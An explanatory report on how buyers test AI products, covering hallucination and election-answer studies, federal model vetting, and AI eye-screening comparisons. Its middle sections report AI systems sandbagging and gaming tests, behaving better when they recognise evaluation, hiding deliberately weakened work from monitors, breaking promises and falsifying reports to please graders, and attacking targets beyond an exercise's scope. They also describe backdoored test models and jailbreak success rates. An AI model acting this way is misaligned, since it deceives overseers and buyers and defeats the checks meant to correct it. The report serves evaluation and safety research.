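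The testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes an overall Intelligence Index and a separate test of factual knowledge, AA-Omniscience. For AA-Omniscience, it reports what it calls a hallucination rate, which is the share of questions a model answers wrongly instead of declining to answer, out of all those it fails to answer correctly. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026), the firm ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on the index and reported a hallucination rate of 11% at high effort. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026), it ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second and reported a rate of 59% at maximum effort.

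Two models near the top of the index therefore differed more than fivefold in how often they guessed. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had a rate of 50% at maximum effort. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%, although Gemini 4 Carbon led the index. Four models tested at different effort settings are too few to establish how ability and guessing are related in general, but they do show that a buyer can't infer one from the other.

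The rate alone does not show how many wrong answers users will see, because it leaves out the questions that a model gets right. If a model answers a share *a* of the questions correctly and guesses on a share *g* of the rest, its share of wrong answers is

$$w=(1-a)\,g$$

If GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon each answered half the questions correctly, GPT-6.2 Astra would give a wrong answer to 29.5% of the questions and Gemini to 5.5%. GPT-6.2 Astra could in principle close this gap by answering more questions correctly, but the number it failed to answer correctly would have to be less than a fifth of Gemini's.

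A low guessing rate isn't enough either, since a model that refused every question would have a rate of zero. A buyer needs separate figures for how often the model is right, is wrong and declines to answer, because a single total combines them.

### The October 2026 election test

Before the US midterm elections, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a comparison of seven AI services: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two Google search features. The testers took common questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions and asked them word for word about 63 competitive races. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026) presented results in late October in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. By then the testers had collected 151,872 answers.

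In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong on a stated fact. The testers judged that 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline or skipping a required step. Claude was wrong or outdated on about a third of the voting questions, Copilot on a quarter and ChatGPT on a tenth. Across all types of questions, Claude and Copilot produced three-quarters of the clear errors. If every service gave the same number of answers, those two had a clear-error rate about 7.5 times that of the other five.

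Anthropic disputed whether the test had covered the product voters use. According to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026), the company said that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. A developer interface lets other software send requests directly to a model, without going through the vendor's chatbot site. The nonprofit replied that it had found similar results on the web interface.

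If the results really were comparable, missing safeguards do not explain most of Claude's errors. The clearest test would be to ask the same questions on the same day through both interfaces and publish both error rates. Until then, Anthropic's objection is a good reason for caution about the exact figure but a weak one for dismissing Claude's poor result.

Anthropic's own evidence does not refute the testers. *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) says the company's safeguards include directing people to accurate voting information, and *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) says they pointed people to reliable sources. But an answer can link to an official website and still give the wrong deadline. That error may harm a voter who trusts the answer, though one who clicks the link will probably be fine.

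For some buyers, the developer interface is also the right thing to test. The General Services Administration (GSA) told FedScoop in 2025 that it used commercial models through the cloud services of Microsoft, Amazon and Google, within its own infrastructure. An agency that gets a model this way can't assume the model comes with the protections of the vendor's public chatbot. It should test the model with the safeguards that will be in place when its staff or the public use it.

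The timing of a chatbot's errors also matters. In a one-week sample from before mid-October, about 0.51% of US conversations on Anthropic's consumer app were specifically about elections or voting. On Election Day, the figure was more than 5%. A test that weighted topics by their usual share of conversations would give voting questions almost no weight, even though they become about ten times as common when a wrong answer can do the most harm.

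The results also varied by language. In three states, the testers asked four questions in Spanish as well as English. The services gave a refusal, an error or no answer to 32% of the Spanish voting questions, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. Not answering may be safer than giving a wrong deadline, but it leaves Spanish speakers with less help.

A second check by the same testers produced a different ranking. On October 20 the firm Wedgewood Polls admitted fabricating survey data. *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (Innovating for the Public Good, 2026) found 869 answers that had repeated the firm's numbers. Copilot accounted for 298 of these, ChatGPT for 258, Claude for 147 and Gemini for 13. ChatGPT had made far fewer mistakes than Claude about voting rules, but it repeated the fake polls more often.

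These are totals, so a low count may mean that a chatbot seldom cited polls, not that it was better at spotting fake ones. The services took the fake figures mostly from websites that collect polls, and The New York Times and other major outlets also picked them up. Still, a buyer who ranked the services only on voting rules would have learned little about how they handle contaminated sources.

Microsoft told NPR that it had since improved Copilot's election answers. If so, Copilot's October result no longer describes the product, but the improvement needs its own test before anyone can rely on it.

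### USAi's tests

GSA opened its chatbot platform, USAi, in August 2025. FedScoop's *GSA to unveil USAi, a new tool for federal agencies* describes three evaluations that a model undergoes before it appears there. The first checks safety, for example whether the model produces hate speech. The second measures how well it answers questions. In the third, testers attack the model to see how it responds.

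Zach Whitman, GSA's chief AI officer, told FedScoop that GSA tests a model with no system prompt, with an ordinary one, and with a negative one. This is a sensible precaution after the Grok episode, because it shows how much a model's behavior depends on its instructions. These tests can't cover every prompt an agency might write later, or the tools and documents it might connect to the model.

Whitman also said GSA approves model "families", and spoke of evaluating Grok 3 and Grok 4 together. Approving a family saves time when vendors release new versions every few months. But models in the same family can behave differently. For example, the guessing rate was 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Family approval is safe only if GSA retests new models on the properties that matter.

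Once a model is on USAi, workers can try it on their everyday tasks and compare it directly with others. These trials are much closer to real work than a fixed set of questions, although workers' impressions are a poor way to detect plausible-looking errors. FedScoop's *USAi tool lets agencies test for AI biases, GSA official says* (2025) reports that GSA also gives users scores for each model, including bias scores. Agencies can then buy a model through the normal federal marketplace.

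Each agency receives its own copy of USAi with its own usage data, and GSA cannot see the data of other agencies' users. This separation protects sensitive work and leaves each agency in control of its own risks, but it also makes rare failures harder to find. If ten agencies each see the same strange answer once, each may treat it as a fluke because nobody can see all ten cases.

Grok's absence from USAi suggests that the safety evaluation can keep a product out. The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that GSA had withheld Grok largely because of safety concerns. The site displayed xAI's logo even though Grok was unavailable. But GSA had earlier told FedScoop that a model's absence should not be interpreted as exclusion or a final decision.

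Other buyers did not have to act on GSA's concerns. US Senator Warren (2026) wrote to the defense secretary in March about the Pentagon's reported decision to let xAI into classified systems despite concerns at GSA and the National Security Agency. The two decisions could be consistent, because the Pentagon might use Grok with different safeguards and for different work. But in that case it would need test results for its own configuration.

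USAi has since become a paid service, as Will reported in September in *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says* (2026). FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn't free?* (2026) adds that GSA aims to handle all acquisition and testing issues for paying agencies. Central testing avoids much duplicated effort, and GSA has more experience of it than a small agency would. However, an agency that does no further testing after GSA's approval will miss faults caused by its own prompts, tools or data.

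In October, GSA also issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts that officials can use immediately, ahead of formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). A test result stays useful after the award only if the contract requires the vendor to announce changes to the tested configuration and gives the buyer time to test them.

### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

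NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluates advanced models for the US government. In March 2026 it agreed to help GSA with USAi. GSA announced that the center would provide testing tools, advise on selecting and interpreting benchmarks, and support hands-on testing within real federal workflows. The hands-on testing is the most promising for predicting performance in use because it can include an agency's own documents and procedures.

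The center also runs its own comparisons. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025) compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model outperformed DeepSeek's best on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks.

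The safety differences were much larger. When testers used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get around a model's refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. In simulated tasks, agents built on that DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from the user's task. The American models did better on both ability and safety, but a buyer could not have inferred the size of the safety gap from the ability scores.

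These figures apply to the models as the center ran them. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so a company that runs one can add its own filters, which might block many of the same requests. Vendors have released several generations of models since that test, so a buyer choosing among current ones would need new results.

### ARIA

In May 2024, NIST launched another program, Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), to find failures that appear only when people use an AI application. ARIA combines three types of test. In model testing, evaluators check whether an application can do what its developer claims. In red teaming, people deliberately try to make the application break its rules. In field testing, people use it as they ordinarily would.

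The pilot used three low-risk tasks for applications built on language models. One application had to discuss television series without giving away the plot, another had to suggest meals that suited a person's needs, and the third had to provide accurate travel information. The television task stood in for jobs in which a chatbot has to protect confidential information.

Running all three tests on one application can show where a problem comes from. An application might keep every secret when it answers a fixed list of questions but reveal one after a tester coaxes it for ten minutes. Another might withstand attacks but confuse ordinary users. An average would hide both weaknesses, so a buyer would need to see the three results separately.

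In the terms used for biometrics, ARIA's field tests are closer to scenario evaluations than to operational ones, because NIST sets the task, so they can miss hazards that depend on a particular workplace. An application that keeps a plot twist secret also might not keep a medical record secret, because attackers have a much stronger reason to keep trying to get the record.

NIST intended the pilot to develop the method, not to rank products for buyers. Its newer AI Technology Evaluation is more like a conventional contest, but a buyer would still have to find out how a high-scoring model responds to attackers and its own users.

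## Sandbagging and behaviour that changes under test

A buyer can test the exact configuration it plans to use and still get a misleading result, because some products behave differently during tests. Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test, by a vendor or a model. A product can also behave better under test than in use, which is the more likely problem when vendors are competing for a contract.

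### Incentives to score high or low

Vendors competing for a contract want high scores. Fortune (2026) describes an industry practice of rerunning evaluations under different conditions to get the highest scores. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told the magazine that this can take very little time and helps vendors' marketing. They also criticized OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's public report on its tests of that model, for not giving the number of items in an internal test of factual errors. Without that number, a buyer can't work out how much of the score could be luck.

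In other kinds of tests, a vendor can gain from a low score. Developers test their models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, and may have to add costly safeguards or delay a release if the score is high. A vendor can also benefit from a low initial score if the buyer will later reward improvement.

| Purpose of the test | Effect of a high score | Effect of a low score | What pays |
|---|---|---|---|
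| Choosing a contractor | Wins the contract | Loses the contract | Inflating the score |
| Checking for dangerous abilities | More safeguards or a later release | A faster, cheaper release | Underperforming |
| Setting a baseline for improvement payments | Small gains later | Large gains later | Underperforming at first |

A contest can combine these incentives. Suppose a contract is worth $10 million to the winner, and the buyer will also pay $50,000 for each point by which the product later improves on its contest score. A vendor that deliberately scores 5 points too low could earn an extra $250,000, but only if it still wins. If the vendor had an even chance of winning, scoring low would be profitable on average only if it reduced that chance by less than about 1.2 percentage points. Among close rivals, losing 5 points would usually reduce it by far more. The incentive to score low is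 stronger if the buyer measures the baseline after the award, when a low score no longer puts the contract at risk.

Developers sometimes disclose dangerous abilities. OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's Critical level for cybersecurity, which required safeguards even for internal use. Such an announcement can also attract customers who want a capable model.

No vendor in a well-known bake-off has been found to have lost points on purpose. This is weak evidence that it never happens, because a vendor that did so successfully would look mediocre, and agencies keep few records that could later expose it.

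The nearest case involves a safeguard rather than a bake-off. Anthropic wrote in its documentation for Claude Fable 5 that it would limit the model's effectiveness on requests aimed at developing advanced language models, without showing users when it did so. Its reason was that recent models could speed up their own development. The software developer Simon Willison quoted the passage on his weblog. Anthropic had disclosed the policy, though in a 319-page document, and a buyer who compared models on that kind of work could still have mistaken the reduced performance for the limit of the model's ability.

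### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the established case of a product that behaved differently under test. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* explains that the company installed software that detected emissions tests and turned on full emissions controls only during them. The cars met the legal standard for nitrogen oxides, which are harmful pollutants, in the laboratory but emitted up to 40 times that standard in normal driving.

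The official emissions test was the same for every manufacturer, which let regulators compare cars fairly but also made the test recognizable. The EPA's notice to Volkswagen, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, describes software inputs that "precisely track the parameters of the federal test procedure".

Neither the manufacturers' required checks on cars in use nor the EPA's own laboratory checks had revealed a problem. The discovery came after a nonprofit, the International Council on Clean Transportation, hired researchers at West Virginia University to test a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5, all diesels. Both Volkswagens met the emissions limit in the laboratory but far exceeded it on the road, while the BMW mostly stayed within it.

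Including the BMW made the result much more informative. Only the Volkswagens did much worse on the road, so a laboratory bake-off between the three cars could have ranked them wrongly. If all three had done worse, the most likely explanation would have been that real driving is harder than the official test, and the ranking might have stayed the same.

The road test did not show why the Volkswagens polluted more, so regulators had to investigate. *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, a release from California's air regulator, recounts that in September 2015 the company admitted using the software, after the two agencies demanded an explanation. A buyer who finds a similar gap between test and use will also need the right to make the vendor explain it.

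Volkswagen's cars recognized tests because someone had programmed them to do so. Language models can learn to recognize tests without anyone intending it.

### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Researchers look for it in the reasoning a model writes before it answers, in its internal signals, and in its replies when they ask whether a conversation is a test. In 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the subject itself, telling safety researchers, "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening" (Nolan, 2025, *‘I think you’re testing me’*).

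The table collects measurements from OpenAI, *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) and *Evaluation Awareness*. *EvalDetectBench* summarizes earlier results, and *Evaluation Awareness* is an online summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Apollo Research is an independent evaluator that tests models for deception and sabotage.

| Year | Model | Test | Evidence | Awareness found |
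|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Apollo's staged scenarios | Written reasoning | Up to a third of runs |
| 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic's tests | Written statements | Rose from 20% to 80% during training |
| 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic's main behavior tests | Internal signals | About 29% of transcripts |
| 2026 | GPT-5.5, extra-high effort | Apollo's staged scenarios | Written reasoning | 27.7% |
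| 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, extra-high effort | Apollo's staged scenarios | Written reasoning | 41.1% |
| 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | Apollo's staged scenarios | Written reasoning | 50.6% |
| 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Simulated coding work | Written reasoning | 2.8% |
| 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Simulated coding work | Written reasoning | 9.6% |

The tests and measures differ too much to show a steady trend. But GPT-6 Astra showed awareness of being tested far less often in coding work that OpenAI simulated from its employees' past tasks than in Apollo's staged scenarios. This suggests that a bake-off built from the buyer's own past work will be harder to recognize as a test than one built from invented, dramatic scenarios.

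A model's written reasoning reveals only part of its awareness of being tested. In the tests of Claude Mythos Preview, the model expressed awareness in 1.1% of its turns, and internal signals alone indicated it in another 6.5%. Someone who read only the text would have missed about 86% of the turns with clear signs of awareness. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found internal signals that separated test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models it examined. That does not prove that the models use the distinction, because the two sets of prompts may also differ in style or subject.

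Li and colleagues measured how well 12 models could recognize tests when asked, using 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use. They scored each model by AUROC, the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did best in its family. If the ratings follow two bell curves of equal width, models with the lowest and highest scores could sort about 69% and 81% of transcripts correctly when half are tests.

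These figures depend on the method. Changing the questions could move a model's score by up to 0.08, and every model tended to judge transcripts written by Claude as more like real use. Li and colleagues measured only whether models can recognize a test when asked, not whether they notice one unprompted or behave differently because of it.

### How awareness can change a ranking

A model may notice a test without behaving differently. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models, but that this awareness had so far affected its behavior only modestly. OpenAI considers reasoning about grading harmless in itself. However, Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which altering a model's internal signals of awareness changed its safety-related behavior. Awareness can therefore affect behavior, but its usual effect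 is uncertain.

A small calculation shows how it could mislead a buyer. Let *u* be the share of cases in which a model behaves unsafely when it does not suspect a test, *a* the share when it does, and *w* the share of test cases that it recognizes. The test will measure an unsafe rate of

$$m=(1-w)\,u+w\,a$$

Suppose chatbot A is unsafe in 3% of ordinary cases and chatbot B in 2%, and both always behave safely when they recognize a test. If A recognizes 50% of test cases and B recognizes 10%, the test will measure unsafe behaviour in 1.5% of cases for A and 1.8% for B. A buyer comparing these results would pick A, which is unsafe 1.5 times as often in ordinary use. Giving both vendors the same test does not prevent this, because the models differ in how often they recognize it.

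Apollo compared two OpenAI models on a simulated research task. GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. But Apollo warned that Astra's low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about how well it was aligned with its developers' intentions, because Astra so often showed awareness of being tested and Apollo had only three days to test it. Apollo could not compare the two models' awareness because it could not read GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning.

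In OpenAI's simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, Astra produced 34 serious flags for unwanted behavior, 53% fewer than the 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model had written about being tested, the drop was about 57%. Stated awareness of being tested therefore doesn't explain Astra's better record, but this check can't exclude tasks in which a model recognized the test without mentioning it. A buyer can ask for the same comparison whenever a vendor provides the model's reasoning.

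Anthropic has sometimes decided that a test is too recognizable to use. Willison (2025) quotes its explanation for withholding full results from one set of tests of Claude Haiku 4.5. The three scenarios gave the model opportunities for blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime, and it showed clear awareness of being tested in all of them. Anthropic therefore did not trust the results to represent the model's behaviour in real situations of that kind. A buyer should treat a perfect score on such a test with the same caution.

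Awareness of being tested can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave Astra difficult cybersecurity exercises with a simulated internet connection. When the instructions did not mention internet access, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet access, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, so it may have attacked only because it thought nobody would be hurt.

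That would be reassuring only if models could reliably tell a simulation from reality. In earlier security incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated, then went beyond their instructions. A model that treats a real system as a test is itself a hazard for the buyer.

### The UK auditing game

A buyer would need some way to detect a model that underperformed on purpose. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested whether experts could do this. The researchers, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, split into two teams, and the red team prepared five models. It trained two of them to underperform on certain tests unless the input contained a hidden trigger, which let the team prove that the models still had the ability. The other three were benign, though two had odd habits, such as switching languages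 or overusing double negatives.

A blue team of three or four people had to identify which of five models were sandbagging. In the first phase, they had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal signals. They classified only one model correctly. They were more than 90% confident that each benign model was sandbagging, and they concluded that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was sandbagging.

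In the second phase the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. They now caught Cedar and cleared one of the benign models, but became less suspicious of the other sandbagger, Oak. They ended up classifying two of the five models correctly, compared with an average of 2.5 for random guessing.

The methods differed greatly in usefulness:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
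| Reading transcripts | Missed Cedar and made benign models look suspicious |
| Trying different prompts | Raised the scores of some benign models as much as those of sandbaggers |
| Checking internal signals for deception | Correctly pointed to Cedar, but also reacted to harmless habits |
| Training on one correct answer from the same test | Restored the full ability of both sandbaggers, but also improved some benign models |
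| Training on a different test | Helped with Cedar, which underperformed widely, but not with Oak, which did so on one type of task |

The blue team ran out of time to train Oak on the hacking exercises where it was sandbagging. When the researchers trained it on those exercises afterward, its score rose by about 35 percentage points. Similar training had also raised a benign model's score on a science test by 10 points, so improvement alone did not prove sandbagging.

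The blue team raised a false alarm about Yew, a benign copy of a small model the team already trusted, with inactive parts added to make it look larger. The team expected a larger model to do better, so it took Yew's ordinary mistakes as signs of deception. A buyer could make the same error with a vendor whose product does worse than its marketing suggests.

False alarms would be a particular problem in a contest because sandbagging is probably rare. Suppose 5 of 100 entries are sandbagging, and a detection method catches all five but also flags a fifth of the honest entries. A buyer who disqualified every flagged entry would exclude 19 honest entries along with the 5 sandbagging ones.

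Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it. A buyer who wants to know the most a model can do, as in a test for dangerous abilities, can train every entrant on a correct answer without deciding which ones are suspect. In a comparison of ordinary quality, the scores would then describe the models after that training, not the products on sale. Many buyers also get only a vendor's outputs, which would put them in a weaker position than the blue team. In its first phase, that team could examine the models' internal signals and still failed.

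The game does not give a reliable detection rate, because it involved one blue team and ten models, five of them from an easier practice round. In that round, the blue team caught one of two sandbaggers and raised no false alarms. Both sandbaggers in the final game also came from the same original model. A model that learned to sandbag on its own might be easier to catch if it reasoned openly about its plan, or harder if it resisted the training meant to restore its performance.

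Newer models may leave less evidence of sandbagging. When OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to underperform, the model could do so without its monitors detecting it. According to Transformer, an AI news site, the company acknowledged that it would probably fail to catch covert sandbagging. Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, said he was very worried that Astra was already sandbagging covertly on safety tasks it disliked. His concern is informed, but the test shows only what the model could do when instructed.

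### Models that side with their grader

A model can also learn to do whatever graders reward, regardless of what its users want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studies this tendency. During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. If the grader rewards exactly what the developer wants, a model that aims for a high score looks identical to one that aims to do the job well.

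The researchers made the two aims conflict so they could tell them apart. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents, using a different set for each copy. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI leaders who valued honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. If the model follows its grader, the two copies should behave differently on the same task.

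The researchers applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool, which it then needed to finish its work. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Copy taught that the grader rewards finishing | Copy taught that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
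|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second task, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, produced a similar pattern. The researchers also tested harmless choices of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the model sided with the grader more as training went on. The increase was clear on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the other two. The model's choices changed comparatively little when the conflict was between, for example, users and OpenAI's leaders.

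This matters because every bake-off has a grader. Suppose a model's beliefs about what earns a reward vary between settings as much as they did between the two late copies. It might break 9% of its promises in a contest that visibly scores honesty, and 87% in a job where it expects a reward for finishing. The contest score would be accurate for the contest but of almost no use for predicting how the model behaves in the job.

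The effect could also differ between vendors, so a contest could inflate one entrant's results much more than another's. Højmark and colleagues tested two models that other researchers had trained to cheat on coding tasks. This training raised the average shift toward the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other.

These staged experiments may not show what ordinary models do. The o3 versions were not the product that OpenAI sold, and the researchers had planted false beliefs in them. These are good reasons not to treat 87% as a forecast for any product, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the tasks they tested. The staging is less likely to explain the difference between early and late training, because both versions went through it. The researchers also checked other explanations, such as later versions absorbing the documents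 better, and found none that adequately accounted for the change.

There is some evidence of sandbagging in models that nobody had trained to misbehave for an experiment. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report of a Claude Mythos model that obtained the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious. However, the UK AI Security Institute found no instances of Astra sabotaging safety research in tests that did not prompt it to.

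Cheating to raise a score is a more immediate concern in a contest than sandbagging. The evaluator METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. A buyer that checks only the final answers may rank a model highly for work the model did not do.

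## Comparisons run on real cases: AI eye screening

The best evidence in favor of bake-offs comes from tests of software that detects diabetic eye disease. In two large comparisons, one in the US and one in England, researchers ran rival commercial products on photographs that clinics had taken of their patients, then compared the results with grades given by trained people. Because these were ordinary clinic photographs, a product had little chance of detecting the test and behaving differently. The English comparison also included enough cases of severe disease to rank products by how often they made a rare and dangerous error, which most contests can't do.

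### Sensitivity, specificity and the dangerous error

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, at the back of the eye. Early damage usually doesn't affect sight. In the most severe stage, proliferative retinopathy, the eye grows weak new vessels that bleed easily and can detach the retina, and the risk of permanent sight loss is very high. Treatment works best before the patient notices anything wrong, so the UK invites people with diabetes aged 12 and over to have their retinas photographed every one or two years. In England, a grader looks at each set of photographs. A second grader checks the sets that show disease and a random 10% of those that seem clear.

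Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom a test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears:

$$\text{sensitivity}=\frac{\text{sick people flagged}}{\text{all sick people}}\qquad \text{specificity}=\frac{\text{healthy people cleared}}{\text{all healthy people}}$$

As with face recognition, the operating point sets the balance between misses and false alarms.

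If software replaces the first grader, a false alarm takes up a few minutes of a human grader's time, but after a miss there is a 90% chance that nobody looks at the photographs again before the patient's next screening. The main safety outcome is therefore how many people with severe disease the software clears.

### The US veterans' comparison

*Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study...* (Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues, 2021) tested seven algorithms from five companies on 311,604 photographs of 23,724 veterans, taken in Seattle and Atlanta between 2006 and 2018. Each company sent a computer loaded with a locked version of its software. The researchers ran the software without an internet connection, erased it afterward, and published the results with the algorithms labeled A to G.

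Measured against the clinics' original grades, sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86% and specificity from 60% to 84%. The veterans' health system refers patients with even mild retinopathy, and the researchers also counted unreadable photographs, which made up 46% of the total, as cases to refer. An algorithm could therefore score badly by clearing photographs it should have rejected, so a low sensitivity does not mean that it missed half of all serious disease. Clearing an unreadable photograph is still a safety problem, because the patient needs another examination.

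To set a better reference standard, specialists regraded 735 visits without seeing the original grades. The clinics' human graders had a sensitivity of 82% and a specificity of 84% on this sample. Only algorithm G came close on both measures, with 80% and 81%. Algorithms E and F were more sensitive, at 93%, but raised more false alarms.

The human graders caught every readable case of proliferative disease in the sample, while algorithm A missed 11 of 43 (25.6%). With so few cases, the algorithm's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 40%. By the rule of three, the humans' true miss rate could be as high as about 7%.

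Every algorithm in the test already had regulatory approval or was in clinical use somewhere, and one had approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Yet three of the seven did worse than the human graders at finding moderate or more severe disease. Lee and colleagues warned that using such algorithms would pose "a serious patient safety hazard". The University of Washington, which led the study, said in its announcement, *AI algorithms detect diabetic eye disease inconsistently*, that the algorithms do not perform as well as claimed.

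The comparison with vendors' claims is less direct than it seems, because many earlier studies removed poor photographs before testing and some defined disease differently. IDx-DR, the first AI system that the FDA cleared to detect diabetic retinopathy on its own, achieved 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity in a trial of 900 people, according to *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia*. But that trial counted only more-than-mild disease, and IDx-DR's maker did not enter the veterans' comparison.

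Results depended on the clinic as well as the algorithm. About 16% of visits in Seattle produced unreadable photographs, compared with 2.5% in Atlanta, where staff dilated every patient's pupils, trained photographers extensively and retook poor pictures. Among the people an algorithm cleared, 91% to 98% in Atlanta did not need referral, compared with 78% to 91% in Seattle. A Seattle buyer who relied on Atlanta's results would have overestimated how reliably the software cleared patients.

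Lee and colleagues also estimated labor savings, but only for algorithms E, F and G, which had matched the human graders on moderate or more severe disease. Algorithm G would save the most, about $18 per visit if it replaced an ophthalmologist's reading, because it cleared more people than E or F. If the estimate had covered every algorithm, A would probably have saved the most, even though it missed a quarter of the proliferative cases, because it cleared more healthy people than any other.

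### The English comparison

In 2025, Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues published a larger comparison, *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*, with results for eight named products. They used 1.2 million photographs from 202,886 consecutive visits to the North East London screening program in 2021 and 2022, so nobody had picked out the easy cases. About 39% of the visits were by South Asian people, 32% by white people and 17% by Black people.

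Homerton Healthcare, the public health trust that runs the program, held the data. Its staff removed identifying details and loaded the photographs into a secure environment, where the products ran offline. They stored the human grades separately, where vendors could not reach them. No vendor had trained its software on these photographs, and the research team had no commercial interest in any of the products. The separation was especially important because one entrant, NEC, already supplied the software the program uses to store its images.

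The main measure was sensitivity for referable disease, meaning moderate or worse retinopathy, or any damage to the macula, the central part of the retina. The products' sensitivity ranged from 83.7% to 98.7%. For proliferative disease alone, it ranged from 95.8% to 99.5%.

### Missed cases per 100,000 people

Small differences in sensitivity are easier to judge as numbers of patients. If a share *p* of the people screened have a disease and the software has sensitivity *s*, the number it misses per 100,000 people is

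$$M=100{,}000\times p\times(1-s)$$

Of the 201,438 London visits with complete grades, 1,978 involved proliferative disease, or about 982 per 100,000. NEC's software, with a sensitivity of 99.5%, would miss about five of those 982 cases (982 × 0.005). OphtAI, with 95.8%, would miss about 41 (982 × 0.042). The table shows the same calculation for every product, treating each visit as one person.

| Product | Sensitivity, referable disease | Sensitivity, proliferative disease | Referable cases missed | Proliferative cases missed | People flagged without referable disease |
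|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 98.7% | 99.5% | 160 | 5 | 59,100 |
| EyeArt | 98.2% | 99.4% | 220 | 6 | 33,900 |
| DRISTi | 87.2% | 98.7% | 1,560 | 13 | 37,400 |
| Retmarker | 83.7% | 97.7% | 1,980 | 23 | 20,900 |
| EyeCheckup | 95.8% | 97.5% | 510 | 25 | 51,100 |
| Remidio | 87.0% | 97.1% | 1,580 | 28 | 16,200 |
| MONA | 84.2% | 96.8% | 1,920 | 31 | 11,500 |
| OphtAI | 89.8% | 95.8% | 1,240 | 41 | 21,700 |

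A buyer who ranked the products on all referable disease would have misjudged how often some of them make the dangerous error of missing proliferative disease. Retmarker came last on referable disease but fourth on proliferative disease, and OphtAI's ranks were the reverse. Mild retinopathy with macular damage accounted for three-quarters of the referable cases, so the overall figure depends mostly on how well a product detects it.

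Chance explains little of the difference between products. Their sensitivity for proliferative disease differed by up to 3.7 percentage points, and with 1,978 proliferative cases, chance would typically shift a product's sensitivity by less than half a point. The test can distinguish OphtAI from both NEC and EyeArt on proliferative disease, but the gap between NEC and EyeArt is small enough to be due to chance.

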